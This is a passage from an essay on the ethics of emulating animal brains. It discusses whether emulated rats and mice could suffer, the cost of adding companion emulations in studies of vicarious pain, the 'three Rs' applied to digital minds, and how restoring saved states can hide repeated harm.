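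Chomanski calls these proposals schematic, and his evidence for them is weaker than his evidence against the existing institutions. He also doesn't discuss how someone bringing a lawsuit would prove that an emulated rat had suffered. A laboratory could make that harder by running the rat alone and without a voice. Labs would have less reason to do this if courts couldn't treat silence as evidence of comfort, or if labs had to store recordings of the emulation's neural activity and show them to the other side.

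### The cost of a second emulation

Emulating a companion animal makes bystander tests possible, but the companion may also suffer. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, review evidence that rodents show signs of fear and pain when they witness fear or pain in others, and that this response depends on brain regions also central to human empathy. They say that nobody can know directly how this feels to a rodent, though the similar brain structures suggest some similarity in the experience. An accurate emulation would copy those structures too.

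Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, suggests that something like the "three Rs" of animal research might guide work on some digital creatures. Under the three Rs, researchers replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods to cause less distress. Refinement and reduction conflict in studies of social signs of pain, because giving an injured emulated mouse a companion may ease its pain but doubles the number of animals.

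Often a laboratory can avoid the second emulation by using a scripted demonstrator or listener, which puts one animal at risk instead of two.

If the listener has to be an emulation, the laboratory could choose a donor that didn't become more sensitive beside an injured cage mate. About three in ten of Han's mice didn't. Such an animal could provide company with less risk of acquiring the other's pain, but it would be useless as a bystander because its sensitivity wouldn't change in response to that pain. It might still be distressed, since Han's team classified the mice only by how they responded to touch.

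A susceptible bystander is harder to justify. It could respond to signs that nobody had thought to measure, and in the invented example its change raises the chance of pain to 88 per cent. But the laboratory can already read every neuron in the injured animal, and observing a bystander can't resolve Mandelbaum's objection. Including one is easiest to justify when the laboratory wants to learn how pain passes from one animal to another, which it can't study in a single emulation.

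Saved states make it easy to undercount the harm an experiment does. After every run, a laboratory could restore the injured animal and its companion to the moment before the injury, so that neither remembered it. If emulated animals can suffer, ten one-hour runs would still put the injured animal through ten hours of pain, and perhaps its companion through another ten.
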